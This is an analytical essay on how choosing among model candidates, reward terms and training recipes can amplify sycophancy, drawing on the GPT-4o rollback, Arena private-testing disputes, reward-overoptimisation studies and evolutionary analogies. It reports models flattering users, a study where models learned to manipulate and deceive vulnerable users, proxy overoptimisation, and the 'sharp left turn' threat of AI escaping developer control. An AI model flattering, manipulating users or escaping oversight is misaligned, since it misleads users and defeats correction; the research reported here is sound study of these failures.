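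How much users would notice depends on how much the candidates vary. On a 100-point test of sycophancy, shipping the most sycophantic of 27 candidates instead of an average one adds about 4 points if the standard deviation is 2 points, and about 20 if it is 10. OpenAI had a handful of finalists for the April 2025 update of GPT-4o. If there were five, and they differed only by chance, the most flattering would have been a little over one standard deviation above the average.

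The last column gives log₂ N, the number of yes-or-no questions needed to identify one candidate among N. For 27 models, that is fewer than five questions, which provide enough information to identify an existing model but far too little to describe a new behaviour.

A bell curve is a poor way to estimate the effect of choosing among models when their training recipes differ. Suppose nine candidates score 20 for flattery and a tenth, trained with an extra reward term, scores 60. The average is 24, so releasing the tenth adds 36 points. That is three standard deviations, the most by which any one of ten candidates can exceed their average. The choice has such a large effect only because training made one candidate so unusual.

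Companies also rarely choose by the trait itself. If OpenAI picks the model that users like best, flattery rises only to the extent that better-liked candidates flatter more. If scores follow a bell curve, the expected rise is the lead in the table multiplied by the correlation between approval and flattery. With a correlation of 0.5, choosing the best-liked of ten models raises flattery by 0.77 standard deviations on average. With a correlation of zero, OpenAI may still release a flattering model, but only by chance. The selection term of the Price equation, a covariance, measures the same effect.

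### Real differences and lucky votes

A company can only estimate a candidate model's true average from a limited number of tests or votes, so some of the winner's lead is luck. That part of the lead fades once more people have voted, but any real difference remains after release.

Singh and colleagues use the Arena's own statistical method to calculate how much luck affects a model's score. The standard deviation of the error in a score is about 347 divided by the square root of the model's number of votes, or 6.3 points after 3,000 votes and 11 after 1,000. On average, the share of the winner's lead that reflects true skill is the variance of true skill divided by the total variance (variance is the standard deviation squared). For 27 variants with 3,000 votes each, this gives the following results.

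| Standard deviation of true skill | Winner's measured lead | Real part | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13 | 0 | 13 |
| 5 | 16 | 6 | 10 |
| 20 | 42 | 38 | 4 |

If the variants are nearly identical, testing more of them mostly collects luck. If they really differ, most of the gain is real.

Singh and colleagues also tried this on the live site in March 2025, with image-reading models from the AI company Cohere. They entered two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B without telling the organisers, then two different variants of the larger Aya-Vision-32B. Both variants had been strong final candidates by internal measures.

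| Models | Scores | Margins of error | Difference | Other models in between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aya-Vision-8B, identical copies | 1052 and 1069 | ±21/22 and ±19/23 | 17 | 4 |
| Aya-Vision-32B, different variants | 1059 and 1097 | ±18/23 and ±29/25 | 38 | 9 |

The 17-point difference between the identical copies' scores can only be luck. LMArena replied that the scores' confidence intervals overlapped and complained that the paper had omitted them. (LMArena quoted the lower score as 1054, and the revised paper includes the intervals.) LMArena is right that the difference isn't evidence about the models' quality. But a company that could publish only the higher score would still have moved past four competitors without changing the model's weights.

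At least part of the 38-point gap between the larger models is probably real. If the margins are the usual 95 per cent intervals, the gap is a little over twice its standard error, so chance alone would rarely produce it. But the intervals overlap, and one pair of models is very little evidence of how much candidates usually differ.

The two sides argued hardest about a simulation. In the original version, according to LMArena, Singh and colleagues drew scores from a bell curve around 1200 and plotted the highest score against the number of draws. LMArena objected that the result depended entirely on the curve's width, which Singh and colleagues had picked arbitrarily. The revised version simulates battles between models and calculates scores with the Bradley-Terry method, as the Arena does, but it still assumes how much the variants differ in skill.

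The revised paper also reports the gain inconsistently. Its summary of findings gives about 100 points from testing 10 variants, while the main text and appendix give about 50 points from testing 20. The first figure would need a standard deviation of about 65 points and the second about 27. The smaller gain is the better one to use because it appears wherever the paper explains the method. The larger may be left over from the earlier version, since LMArena's technical note *Feedback on Figure 7* quotes the original claim as 100 points from 20 variants.

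LMArena ran its own simulation with identical submissions and found negligible differences after 50 variants, an effect it put at a tenth of the one claimed. For 50 tests and 3,000 votes, LMArena estimates a gain of 11 points. The formula that Singh and colleagues use for identical variants gives 17.7 points, or about 14 with the exact expected maximum instead of their approximation. The two sides' estimates of the gain from luck therefore differ by only a few points.

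Singh and colleagues disagree with LMArena about how to treat real differences between variants. They consider it unrealistic to assume that variants are identical, because companies test models that differ in data, settings and random starts. If true skill has a standard deviation of 20 points, they estimate that testing 50 variants yields a gain of about 56 points, and that collecting more votes would not remove this gain. LMArena answers that any sizeable gain must come from a better model. In a statement quoted by The Decoder, it said it was positive if "pre-release testing and data" help models suit millions of people's preferences.

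LMArena has the better case on the narrow question of whether the score is accurate. A model that voters really prefer deserves a higher score, provided the company releases that model. But LMArena's answer also implies that private testing can produce a real increase in a trait that voters enjoy and would be better off without.

### Training on Arena conversations

Singh and colleagues also measured what a company could gain by training on data from the Arena. They fine-tuned three versions of a base model with 7 billion weights from Cohere's Command family, using identical settings but different shares of Arena conversations in the data. They compared each version with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena users, with GPT-4o as the judge.

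| Share of Arena data | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU, a knowledge test |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent, while the score on general knowledge did not improve. That rise is worth about 204 points on the Arena's scale. Even choosing the best of a million variants would add only about 97 points if their true skill had a standard deviation of 20 points. The team trained only three models and did not try to find the best settings, so a company with more data might gain more.

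Familiar questions may explain part of the rise. Arena users often ask the same questions, and 7.3 per cent of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January. Training on past prompts can therefore prepare a model for future ones. The model may also learn what kind of answer wins, but the experiment didn't separate the two effects or measure flattery or any other trait of tone.

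LMArena objected that ArenaHard is a static test with an AI judge and no human votes, so the result does not show a 112 per cent gain on the Arena itself. The criticism is fair, and Singh and colleagues now specify ArenaHard in their abstract. They point out that the test's rankings correlate 98.6 per cent with those from human votes. But a test can rank ordinary models correctly and still overstate the performance of one trained on the same kind of prompts. The conversion to 204 points therefore gives only a rough idea of scale. Even so, a real gain half as big would still exceed anything that choosing among a few dozen similar variants is likely to achieve.

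### One reward model used in two ways

A cleaner comparison would use the same signal for choosing and for training. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) ran the classic experiment of this kind in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human judgements are expensive, they used one reward model, the "gold standard", in place of people. They trained other reward models, the proxies, on preference labels from the gold model. Then they optimised a language model against a proxy and measured how the gold score changed.

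They did this in two ways. In best-of-N, the language model generates N answers to a prompt and the researchers keep the one with the highest proxy score, without changing the weights. In reinforcement learning, they use the proxy's scores to update the weights. To put both methods on one scale, they measured how far the answers had moved from the original model's.

Their measure, KL divergence, takes each answer that the new procedure gives, works out how many times more likely it has become, and averages the logarithms of those ratios. With natural logarithms, the unit is a nat. For best-of-N there is a simple formula:

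KL = ln N − (N − 1) / N

This gives 1.4 nats for 10 answers and 2.3 for 27. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score rises above its starting point as follows:

- best-of-N: gain = d × (α − β × d)
- reinforcement learning: gain = d × (α − β × ln d)

The constants α and β depend on both the method and the proxy. Broadly, α reflects how useful the proxy is at the start, and β how quickly optimising for it goes wrong. As an invented example for best-of-N, let α be 1 and β be 0.2.

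| Answers to choose from | KL divergence in nats | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 0.90 |
| 27 | 2.3 | 1.06 |
| 1,400 | 6.2 | 1.25 |
| 1,000,000 | 12.8 | 1.02 |

The gain peaks at about 1,400 answers. With a million, the chosen answer has a still higher proxy score but is slightly worse than the one chosen from 27. Some of the million answers score highly because of the proxy's mistakes, and choosing by proxy score selects those answers.

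Reinforcement learning needed more KL divergence than best-of-N both to improve the gold score and to damage it. This is likely because training also changes features of the answers that don't affect the reward, which adds to the divergence. However, the relation between proxy and gold scores was similar for both methods. For a given increase in proxy score, the loss in real quality is therefore about the same whether the developer chose answers or trained on the scores. Adding a penalty for moving away from the original model raised the proxy score for a given divergence, but didn't measurably improve the gold score.

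That experiment is four years old and used an artificial judge, but later work has extended its main result. Many developers now do preference training without a separate reward model, as Meta did in the last stage of Llama 4. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits this kind of training, using GPT-4's judgements to measure quality. The formula had half the error of a quadratic curve in KL divergence, although a quadratic curve in d did about as well. They also found that smaller models, and models allowed less divergence, relied more on simple features such as length. Correcting for length did not prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse. Preference training can therefore exaggerate an easily noticed trait that goes with approval, even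 without a separate reward model that might favour it.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026), a newer study, also examines how much the amount of preference data matters. It starts with a simple model in which the true quality of possible answers follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Under that assumption, the paper proves that a procedure limited to moving K nats from the original model can't improve average quality by more than σ√(2K).

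The proof first shows that the gain is at most K/t + tσ²/2 for any positive t. The tightest limit comes from t = √(2K)/σ, where the two terms are equal and add up to σ√(2K). For the 2.3 nats of best-of-27, the limit is 2.16 standard deviations, so the 2.00 in the first table is close to the most that any method could achieve with the same divergence.

| KL divergence in nats | Limit on the gain, in standard deviations | Answers needed for best-of-N to move as far |
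|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 1.7 | 10 |
| 2.3 | 2.2 | 27 |
| 10 | 4.5 | about 60,000 |
| 20 | 6.3 | about 1.3 billion |

Training is no more efficient per nat than selection, but it can reach 10 or 20 nats without generating billions of answers.

A second limit comes from the amount of preference data. A set of M comparisons involves at most 2M different answers and contains no information about the quality of any others. If a fraction p of all answers is relevant to a given prompt, the comparisons cover about 2pM useful ones, and on average no method can do better than finding the best of those. The expected gain therefore can't exceed σ√(2 ln(1 + 2pM)), which is 4.2 standard deviations for 300,000 comparisons and a p of 1 per cent. In this model, learning from preferences amounts to using an unreliable judge to pick the best of many draws from a bell curve.

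Aouad and colleagues tested the data limit with a 70-billion-weight reward model as the gold standard and much smaller proxies trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, using prompts from Arena users. The best achievable gain grew roughly with the square root of ln M. For the smallest proxy with error-free labels, that curve explained 99.2 per cent of the variation, compared with 57.1 per cent for growth in proportion to M. The evidence for the square root itself is weaker, because growth in proportion to ln M explained 99.0 per cent and fitted slightly better than the square root when the labels contained random errors.

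The researchers got much the same results with best-of-N and with exponential tilting, an idealised version of reinforcement learning. Tilting multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(b × reward), where b controls the strength, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. But the researchers applied it to answers that a fixed model had already written, and they list real training as future work. Their results show that choosing and idealised training follow the same law when both work on the same answers, but not what happens when training leads a model to write answers it would almost never have written before.

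Tilting can also change a trait that the reward doesn't directly measure. For a small b, the trait's average changes by b times the covariance between trait and reward among the original model's answers. Flattery therefore rises if flattering answers tend to earn more reward, and falls if they tend to earn less, even if the reward model mistakenly favours some of them. When a company chooses between finished models, the direction of the change depends on the covariance across candidate models instead of answers.

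### What happens to flattery

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) compared how the two uses of a reward model affect sycophancy. They first found that when people chose between two answers, agreement with the user's views was among the best predictors of their choice. They then examined the reward model Anthropic used to train Claude 2.

In the best-of-N test, this reward model picked more sycophantic answers than it did when prompted to look for truthful ones. Yet the answers it picked without that prompt were less likely than unselected answers to give in to a user's wrong answer or repeat a user's mistake, two of the three kinds of sycophancy measured. The reward model somewhat favored sycophancy, but it also favored answers that were better in other ways, and in this case that had the larger effect.

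The researchers also measured sycophancy over the course of Claude 2's reinforcement learning. Some kinds increased, but the model was already sycophantic when that stage began, so earlier training must have contributed. They noted that if the reward model had strongly penalised sycophancy, reinforcement learning should have removed it, which did not happen. The comparison with best-of-N is imperfect because the reinforcement learning was a production run, not an experiment designed to match the best-of-N test. Still, the mixed results are a good reason not to assume that using human approval, either to train models or to choose among them, always makes a model more flattering.

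User feedback can have much worse effects when some users are easy to exploit. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained models on ratings from users simulated by other language models, in settings such as therapy-style conversations and booking assistance. The models reliably learned to manipulate or deceive users when this earned good ratings. Even when only 2 per cent of users were vulnerable, the models learned to recognise and manipulate them while treating everyone else normally. Adding safety training or using another model to filter out bad answers helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others.

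A release decision based on average ratings would have trouble producing this result. Suppose that 2 per cent of users are vulnerable and that manipulation raises the share of them who give a thumbs-up from 50 to 100 per cent. The overall approval rate then rises by one percentage point. An A/B test would need about 20,000 ratings for each version to detect that difference with reasonable confidence, and staff would then see a slightly more popular model. They might well ship it, but a candidate that manipulates vulnerable users would already have to exist. Training can build up the habit because it rewards each conversation separately, including those with the vulnerable 2 per cent.

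The study simulated these users and made them susceptible by design, so it shows what training on feedback can do, not how often it happens. About five months after the study appeared, OpenAI added real users' thumbs ratings to the training of GPT-4o. The resulting flattery was much broader than the targeted manipulation in the experiment. That difference makes sense if mild flattery pleases a large share of users, because learning to identify susceptible users would then do little to improve a model's ratings.

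### From answers to models

Most of these experiments involve selection among answers, while a release decision involves selection among models. The formulas look the same, but the standard deviation measures spread across answers in the first case and across models in the second.

A model's answers to one prompt can range from blunt criticism to lavish praise. Its overall level of flattery is an average over thousands of answers, in which most of that variation cancels out, so models from the same recipe may have very similar averages. Suppose that flattery scores have a standard deviation of 10 points across single answers and 2 points across the candidate models' averages. Always choosing the most flattering of 27 answers then raises the average by about 20 points, while choosing the most flattering of 27 models raises it by about 4.

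Best-of-N over answers also makes a new choice for every prompt. Over 10,000 prompts, picking one of 27 answers each time can carry up to 47,500 bits of information, compared with 4.75 for one choice among 27 models. The chosen answers can be flattering about poems and strict about arithmetic if the reward model scores those answers highest, whereas a company choosing between models has to accept all of a model's traits together.

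If a developer trains a model on its most flattering answers, its average flattery may rise by up to 20 points in the example, and its new answers will vary around that higher average. The developer can then pick the most flattering of those and train again. In practice the gains shrink, because a model doesn't fully learn what it trains on and its answers become more alike. But even two rounds could raise its average to a level that was extremely rare among its original answers. A company that chooses among finished models gains 4 points once, and can gain more only if the next set of candidates somehow starts from the model it chose.

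The constants that Gao and colleagues fitted for answers should not be applied to models, because nobody has measured KL divergence or over-optimisation for a choice among release candidates. The best candidate's expected lead can still be calculated in the same way if the candidates' scores follow a bell curve, and that lead can still be divided into real differences and luck. Selecting on a proxy can still reduce true quality if taken far enough, but a few dozen candidates are usually too few for that decline to begin.

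If training has already used the same signal heavily, however, the candidates may be past the point where more approval means better answers. Choosing the best-liked one then moves the trait a little further in the wrong direction. That shift may be small compared with the effect of training, but choosing by another measure could have moved the trait the other way.

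## Is choosing between model versions a form of natural selection?

A company that trains five models and releases one has made a selection in the everyday sense. Natural selection requires more than that. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's argument to three conditions, which Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, calls perhaps the most commonly cited summary of the theory:

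- Variation: the individuals in a population differ in form or behaviour.
- Differential fitness: individuals with different traits survive and reproduce at different rates.
- Inheritance: parents that contribute more to later generations tend to have offspring that do the same.

A population evolves as long as Lewontin's three conditions hold. Lewontin didn't require genes, because parents and offspring can also resemble each other through culture. He didn't require competition for scarce resources either. Two strains of bacteria with more broth than they can use still undergo natural selection if one divides faster. AI models could therefore meet the conditions if something counts as their offspring.

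### What counts as a model's offspring?

Candidates vary because they come from different recipes and random starts. Fitness is harder to define because a model can succeed in two ways. Its developer can ship it, running many copies for users, or build on it, using it to make a later model. Building on a model is closer to reproduction, since shipped copies are identical and running them doesn't produce a new version. A developer can do either without the other. OpenAI planned to build on GPT-6.1 Astra after deciding not to release it, and a company can also ship a model and then start the next one from older weights.

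Suppose a company ships the best-liked of five models, then trains five more from the same base with the same recipe. The new models will be no better liked on average than the first five were, because they inherit nothing from the winner. The company has sorted its models, but they haven't evolved. Lewontin reports a theory about a similar stage before life began, when the first complex organic molecules formed without using existing ones as templates. These molecules varied but had no offspring, so natural selection could not act on them.

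Traits can pass between models in at least four ways. The most direct is through weights, since a developer who continues training a finished model keeps every trait the extra training doesn't remove. Data can also carry a trait, as when GPT-5.5 learned from an earlier model's answers about goblins. Reward code passes on the cause of a trait, so a team that reuses a reward term favouring flattery will probably get another flattering model, even if it has deleted the old weights and answers. Researchers' habits have a similar effect but leave fewer records. People who believe that thumbs-up ratings improve a model will tend to use them again, and may take that belief to their next employer.

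Inheritance makes a large difference over several releases. Suppose a recipe produces models averaging 20 points on a test of flattery, with a standard deviation of 2, and the company always ships the most flattering of five. The shipped model will score about 2.3 points above the average candidate. The table gives the expected score of three shipped models in a row.

| Release | Same base and recipe each time | Training continues from the shipped model | Same base, but a new reward term after each release |
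|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.3 | 22.3 | 22.3 |
| 2 | 22.3 | 24.7 | 27.3 |
| 3 | 22.3 | 27.0 | 32.3 |

The continued-training column assumes that further training produces the same spread of scores and doesn't change average flattery. In the last column, each new reward term raises the average by 5 points. The company loses the winner's 2.3-point lead every time it returns to the base model, but it keeps the reward terms.

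### How a reward term survives

The last column is an example of recipe selection, in which developers keep or drop parts of a recipe according to how the resulting models did. For a reward term, it works like this:

1. A team adds a term to the recipe, such as one based on thumbs-up ratings.
2. It trains a model with the term and compares it with a model trained without it.
3. If the model trained with the term does better, the team keeps the term.
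4. The next model trains with the term, which now helps to score its answers throughout reinforcement learning.

A decision about two finished models thereby becomes part of the next model's training signal. The decision provides only one bit of information, whether to keep the term or drop it. But if the term is kept, it affects the rating of every answer in the next run, and each rating can change the weights, so a very small amount of selection can introduce a powerful training signal.

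The trait then needs two explanations. If a model flatters users because thumbs-up ratings were part of its reward, training explains how it learned to flatter, and an earlier choice between models may explain why the ratings were part of the reward. Removing the ratings from the reward and retraining would measure only the effect of training. To test the effect of the earlier choice, one would have to find out whether the team would still have kept the ratings if it had compared the two models in another way, such as with a test of sycophancy.

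The development of GPT-4o is a likely example. Engineers reportedly kept training on user signals because the model did well with users, despite weak results on internal tests. If they had relied on the internal tests alone, they might have dropped the signals before the April 2025 update. We know less about the thumbs-up term itself, because OpenAI hasn't said which measures it used to judge the term or how close the decision was.

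A reward term can also stay in the training recipe without being useful. Nobody may test removing it, especially if that means paying for another training run. Or a team may add a faulty reward term at the same time as cleaner data, and the data may improve the model enough for both to stay. Geneticists call the equivalent in organisms hitchhiking. *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws* (Sober, 2010) explains that selection for one gene can spread a neutral or harmful neighbour on the same chromosome. Testing changes separately, as OpenAI did, guards against hitchhiking, but it doesn't reveal changes that cause harm only in combination.

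### An algorithm that trains and selects

Population-based training combines gradient descent and selection in a single algorithm, with each in its own step. Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017), in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, used it to train groups of between 10 and 80 game-playing programs, called agents. Every agent had its own weights and its own settings, such as its learning rate. The agents trained in parallel, each repeating this cycle:

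1. *Step*: gradient descent adjusts the agent's weights, using its current settings.
2. *Evaluate*: the software averages the agent's rewards from its last ten episodes, or rounds of play.
3. *Ready*: after one to ten million steps of play, the agent becomes eligible for replacement.
4. *Exploit*: if it ranks in the bottom 20 per cent, the software picks an agent at random from the top 20 per cent and copies that agent's weights and settings over its own.
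5. *Explore*: the software changes the copied settings, for example by multiplying each one at random by 0.8 or 1.2, and training resumes.

This process meets all of Lewontin's conditions. The agents vary, the better ones are copied more often, and the copies start with the same weights and nearly the same settings as the originals. Jaderberg and colleagues drew family trees of their agents.

The score that determines which agents are copied can differ from the one that gradient descent improves. Gradient descent needs a score with a slope it can calculate, while selection needs only a number to rank by. Jaderberg and colleagues illustrate the advantage with a small problem in which two numbers, a and b, both start at 0.9 and the true score is

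1.2 − a² − b²

The best possible true score is 1.2, reached when two numbers, a and b, are both zero. Gradient descent can't use the true score, so one worker uses a version that ignores b and the other uses a version that ignores a. If they work separately, each brings one number to zero but leaves the other at 0.9, for a true score of about 0.4. In the experiment, the weaker worker copied the better one's solution every four steps and made a small random change to the direction of its own updates. The pair then reached the best possible score, because each could build on the other's progress. Most of the gain came from the copying, and the random changes added little.

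In experiments with real agents, inheritance improved on a single choice at the end. On DeepMind Lab, a set of 3D tasks, the best of 40 agents trained without copying averaged 93 per cent of human performance. With population-based training, the best of 40 averaged 106 per cent. Both figures include the benefit of choosing the best of 40, so the extra 13 points came from selecting repeatedly and building on the winners. Copying only the weights or only the settings helped less than copying both. On small StarCraft II tasks, the gain was only three points, from 36 to 39 per cent of human performance.

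In the Atari experiments, the settings included the weight of an intrinsic reward, which is a reward that doesn't come from the game's score. The algorithm could therefore copy that weight from a successful agent to a weaker one, which then trained with it. This was an automatic form of recipe selection. Companies select recipes more slowly and rely on human judgement, but in both cases choosing between models also means choosing between training signals.

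*Hypernetwork-Based Augmentation* (2020) applies a similar scheme to data augmentation, which makes altered copies of training examples. In its starting version, the best model's weights and augmentation settings replace those of all the others, so the settings spread along with the weights. The method then replaces this copying with gradient steps. Selection and gradient descent can therefore be alternative ways to tune the same settings.

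### Recipes as genes

The most natural comparison with biology treats the recipe as the genotype (an organism's genes), training as the organism's development, and the finished model as the phenotype (the organism's body and behaviour). In *Evolutionary Meta-Learning in Neural Networks as a Neutral Testing Ground*, the philosopher Daniel Grimmer similarly compares the updates within a training run to an individual's development, and changes to the settings between runs to evolution.

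Biologists and philosophers distinguish between replicators, which are copied, and interactors, which deal with their environment as whole units. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection*, selection acts directly on interactors, and their success determines which replicators spread. Similarly, users encounter a model rather than the reward term used to train it, but their reactions to the model can decide whether developers use that reward term to train the next one.

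The comparison's most important weakness concerns what a model learns. An animal's learning can affect how many offspring it has, but it doesn't rewrite the genes it passes on. Midler and Vazquez (2026), in *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*, reproduced this arrangement in small neural networks. They let each network learn a task by gradient descent, tested it, and then made the next generation by adding random noise to the best performers' weights from *before* learning. On a task of matching items to their attributes, 4,000 generations of this didn't improve the networks' performance before learning, but it cut the training they needed from 1,597 passes through the data to 148. The journal assessed the evidence as incomplete, but the experiment is still a clear example of inheritance that excludes learning.

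Midler and Vazquez describe the alternative, passing on learned weights, as Lamarckian, meaning that offspring inherit traits their parents acquired during life. Population-based training does this each time it copies an agent, so one agent's lucky discovery soon spreads to others. AI companies do it whenever they continue training a finished model or train a new model on an old one's answers. If they discard the old weights and answers and keep only the training recipe, inheritance is closer to the biological kind, and although the next model may still learn to flatter, it has to learn this from scratch.

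AI developers also design much of the variation among their models, and only the differences that come from random starts resemble undirected mutation. Darwin wrote in *Selection by Man*, a chapter of his later book on domesticated animals and plants, that people do not try to make organisms vary, although they cause variation by accident when they crossbreed them or change their living conditions. OpenAI, however, added the thumbs-up term on purpose, presumably expecting it to help. Deliberate changes like this can push a whole group of candidates in one direction before anyone compares them, and if every candidate has the same fault, choosing among them can't remove it.

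Recipes can also mix far more freely than genes do in animals. A team can combine parts of several recipes or use a reward model someone else published, as *Rufus-Air* did. A flaw in a popular reward model could therefore appear in models from unrelated companies, even if none of them copied another's weights.

Finally, most companies have few candidates to choose from. Darwin quotes a remark that sheep in parts of Yorkshire "never can be improved" because poor people kept them in small lots. Large nurseries did better with plants because a useful variation is more likely to turn up in a large stock. Similarly, Jaderberg and colleagues got less reliable and sometimes poorer results with populations of 10 or fewer, while populations of 20 to 40 were enough for consistent gains. OpenAI had only a handful of finalists for the April 2025 update. Recipe selection is less limited in this way because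 teams can test many variations on small models with little compute, although what works on a small model may not work on a large one.

### Why releases are a slow way to evolve

Lewontin also explains why selection is stronger at some levels than at others. Evolution goes faster when the units being selected differ more in fitness, pass on their traits more faithfully and have shorter generations. He argues that selection among whole populations is nearly always weaker than selection among individuals, because many individuals are born and die in the lifetime of one population.

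Choosing which model to release also allows far fewer rounds of selection than gradient descent does. OpenAI issued five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year, which allowed about five rounds of choosing a model to ship, while gradient descent takes thousands of steps in a single run. Experiments with training recipes fall somewhere in between. The Tülu 3 team ran on the order of thousands of experiments and evaluations before its final recipe, so recipe selection can have many more rounds than release selection. If the results keep passing into later recipes, recipe selection may well shape models more than the choice of which finalist to ship.

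Selection can also work in opposite directions at different levels. Lewontin's example is a gene called t in house mice. In males with one copy, about 85 per cent of the effective sperm carry the gene, so it spreads quickly. But males with two copies are sterile, which limits its spread, and small groups die out when all their males are sterile. The gene's frequency depends on the balance between these effects.

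Training and release decisions can oppose each other in much the same way. Reinforcement learning may favour answers that flatter users, while a behaviour review blocks the models that flatter most. Reviews are infrequent, however, and blocking a model doesn't change the reward it was trained on. Unless the team also changes how it trains models, the next group of candidates will tend to have the same fault.

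### Breeding without a plan

Recipe selection can meet Lewontin's conditions, and so can release selection when developers build on the model they ship. But people do the selecting in both cases, so breeding is a closer comparison than natural selection. In *The Origin of Species*, Darwin distinguished two ways breeders change their animals. In methodical selection, they work towards a standard they set in advance. In unconscious selection, they keep the animals they value most and breed from them, without intending to change the breed.

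Unconscious selection can still change a breed a great deal. Darwin's example is two flocks of Leicester sheep. Their owners, Mr Buckley and Mr Burgess, had bred from the same original stock for more than fifty years, and nobody suspected either of mixing in other stock. Yet the two flocks looked like different varieties. Darwin thought methodical and unconscious selection could be told apart only in extreme cases, because someone who keeps a good animal usually hopes for offspring like it.

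AI companies intend to change their models, so most of their selection is what Darwin called methodical. OpenAI wanted the April 2025 version of GPT-4o to feel more intuitive, and it used user approval as one measure of success. It didn't plan to make the model flatter people, but it kept the version that users valued most, and that version was more flattering. The selection for flattery was closer to Darwin's unconscious selection, though not entirely unconscious, because some of the staff had noticed the problem.

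Darwin also describes selection by rejection. Once a plant variety is well established, growers just pull up the "rogues", the plants that fall short of the standard, instead of picking out the best. OpenAI did something similar when it held back GPT-6.1 Astra. Rejection removes an unwanted trait only if the standard covers that trait and someone checks for it. In April 2025 OpenAI had a written standard against flattery but no test for it in its launch process.

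A breeder can also get an unwanted trait because it accompanies a wanted one. Darwin called this correlation of growth, and his examples include hairless dogs with imperfect teeth and blue-eyed cats, which he believed were always deaf. If he was right, someone who bred cats for blue eyes would get deaf cats without selecting for deafness. The link between approval and flattery in GPT-4o differs in an important way from the link between blue eyes and deafness.

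### Selecting for approval and getting flattery

The difference is between selection *of* a trait and selection *for* it. Sober (2008) points out in *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism* that only a claim of selection for a trait is a claim about causes.

*From Toys to Games* describes a toy that Sober used to illustrate the difference between "selection of" and "selection for". It contains balls of various sizes and colours, and platforms with holes that get narrower towards the bottom. If the smallest balls all happen to be green, only green balls reach the bottom when someone shakes the toy. There has been selection of green balls but selection for small ones, because balls get through because of their size. Hearts, similarly, pump blood and make a thumping noise, and Sober thinks there may well have been selection for the pumping but not for the noise.

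Sober's distinction doesn't depend on anyone's intentions. If flattery made users approve of HH, the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI launched in April 2025, and their approval led OpenAI to release it, then flattery helped cause the release. In that case, there was selection for flattery as well as for approval, even though nobody at the company wanted a flattering model. Deafness doesn't help a cat get chosen, so it is more like the flattery of GG, the older version that OpenAI restored for its ability in mathematics, science and coding.

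Finding out which description fits HH would require testing its flattery separately from its other qualities. In an example Sober borrows from the critics he is answering, someone who gets tipsy on whisky with ice can try the whisky without the ice and then the ice without the whisky. Geneticists do the same when they disable one of two genes that normally occur together, then the other, then both. OpenAI could compare HH with a version that lacks only the flattery and another that lacks only the improvements in science, coding and intuition. If users preferred the version without flattery just as strongly, the flattery had merely come along with something else. There had been selection for flattery if their preference disappeared.

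Removing flattery from a model is harder than leaving out ice, because retraining usually changes more than one trait. Editors could instead cut only the praise from finished answers. That would work for side-by-side comparisons of single answers, but testing whether the praise brought people back the next day would take much more effort. Flattery might also turn out to have increased approval without deciding the outcome, since HH could have beaten the other finalists by a smaller margin without it.

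The same test applies to parts of a training recipe. A team may keep a thumbs-up reward term because it makes models more popular, but the term may do that mainly by making them flatter users. The team would then be selecting for flattery by keeping the term, and the next model would learn to flatter because flattery raised its reward. Withdrawing one flattering model, as OpenAI did with HH, won't stop this unless the team also changes the reward or how it decides which rewards to keep.

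## What do these cases show in the dispute over evolution as an analogy for AI training?

People who write about the dangers of advanced AI often compare training with evolution to argue that AI abilities will jump suddenly, as human abilities did on an evolutionary timescale, and that trained systems will pursue things their developers never intended. Critics reply that the two processes work too differently for evolution to support either forecast. The documented regressions can test some of the premises in this dispute, but not its largest claims.

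### The argument about a sudden jump

A "sharp left turn" is a feared event in which an AI's abilities suddenly become far more general, and the methods that kept it in line with its developers' wishes stop working. People who expect one often point to human history. Our ancestors changed slowly for millions of years, and then their descendants built cities and rockets in a very short time by evolutionary standards.

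In 2023 the researcher Quintin Pope argued that this history is no evidence about AI. Zvi Mowshowitz summarises the argument and then disputes it in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*. It has four steps:

1. Animals learn during their lives much faster than natural selection changes their genes.
2. In most species, that learning dies with the animal.
3. Human culture let each generation keep part of what the previous one had learned, and this fully explains the jump.
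4. AI developers already carry learning over from one model to the next, so they have no similar gain left to discover.

A brain that adjusts itself twice a second makes about 1.3 billion adjustments in 20 years, while natural selection completes one round per generation. Pope therefore compares gradient descent with learning within a lifetime, not with evolution.

Pope adds that a developer could repeat the human jump only by doing three strange things: deliberately building a second learner inside the training process with no human values in its objective, giving it billions of times more optimisation than the outer process, and leaving it unsupervised. Mowshowitz finds these conditions too strict. He argues that an inner learner would be just as dangerous if it arose by accident, that it would only need to be better at the relevant tasks, and that supervision could exist but be too weak.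 Pope does accept that progress could become very fast if AIs did AI research or gathered their own training data. Mowshowitz thinks both would closely resemble human culture.

The history in Pope's argument is also disputed. Many animals learn by imitating their parents, and some leave useful changes to their surroundings, such as beaver dams. If our ancestors could already pass on a lot, the jump may have come from a change in what they passed on, such as symbolic language. Such a discovery could come suddenly, and it is hard to rule out an equivalent in AI without knowing what happened in humans.

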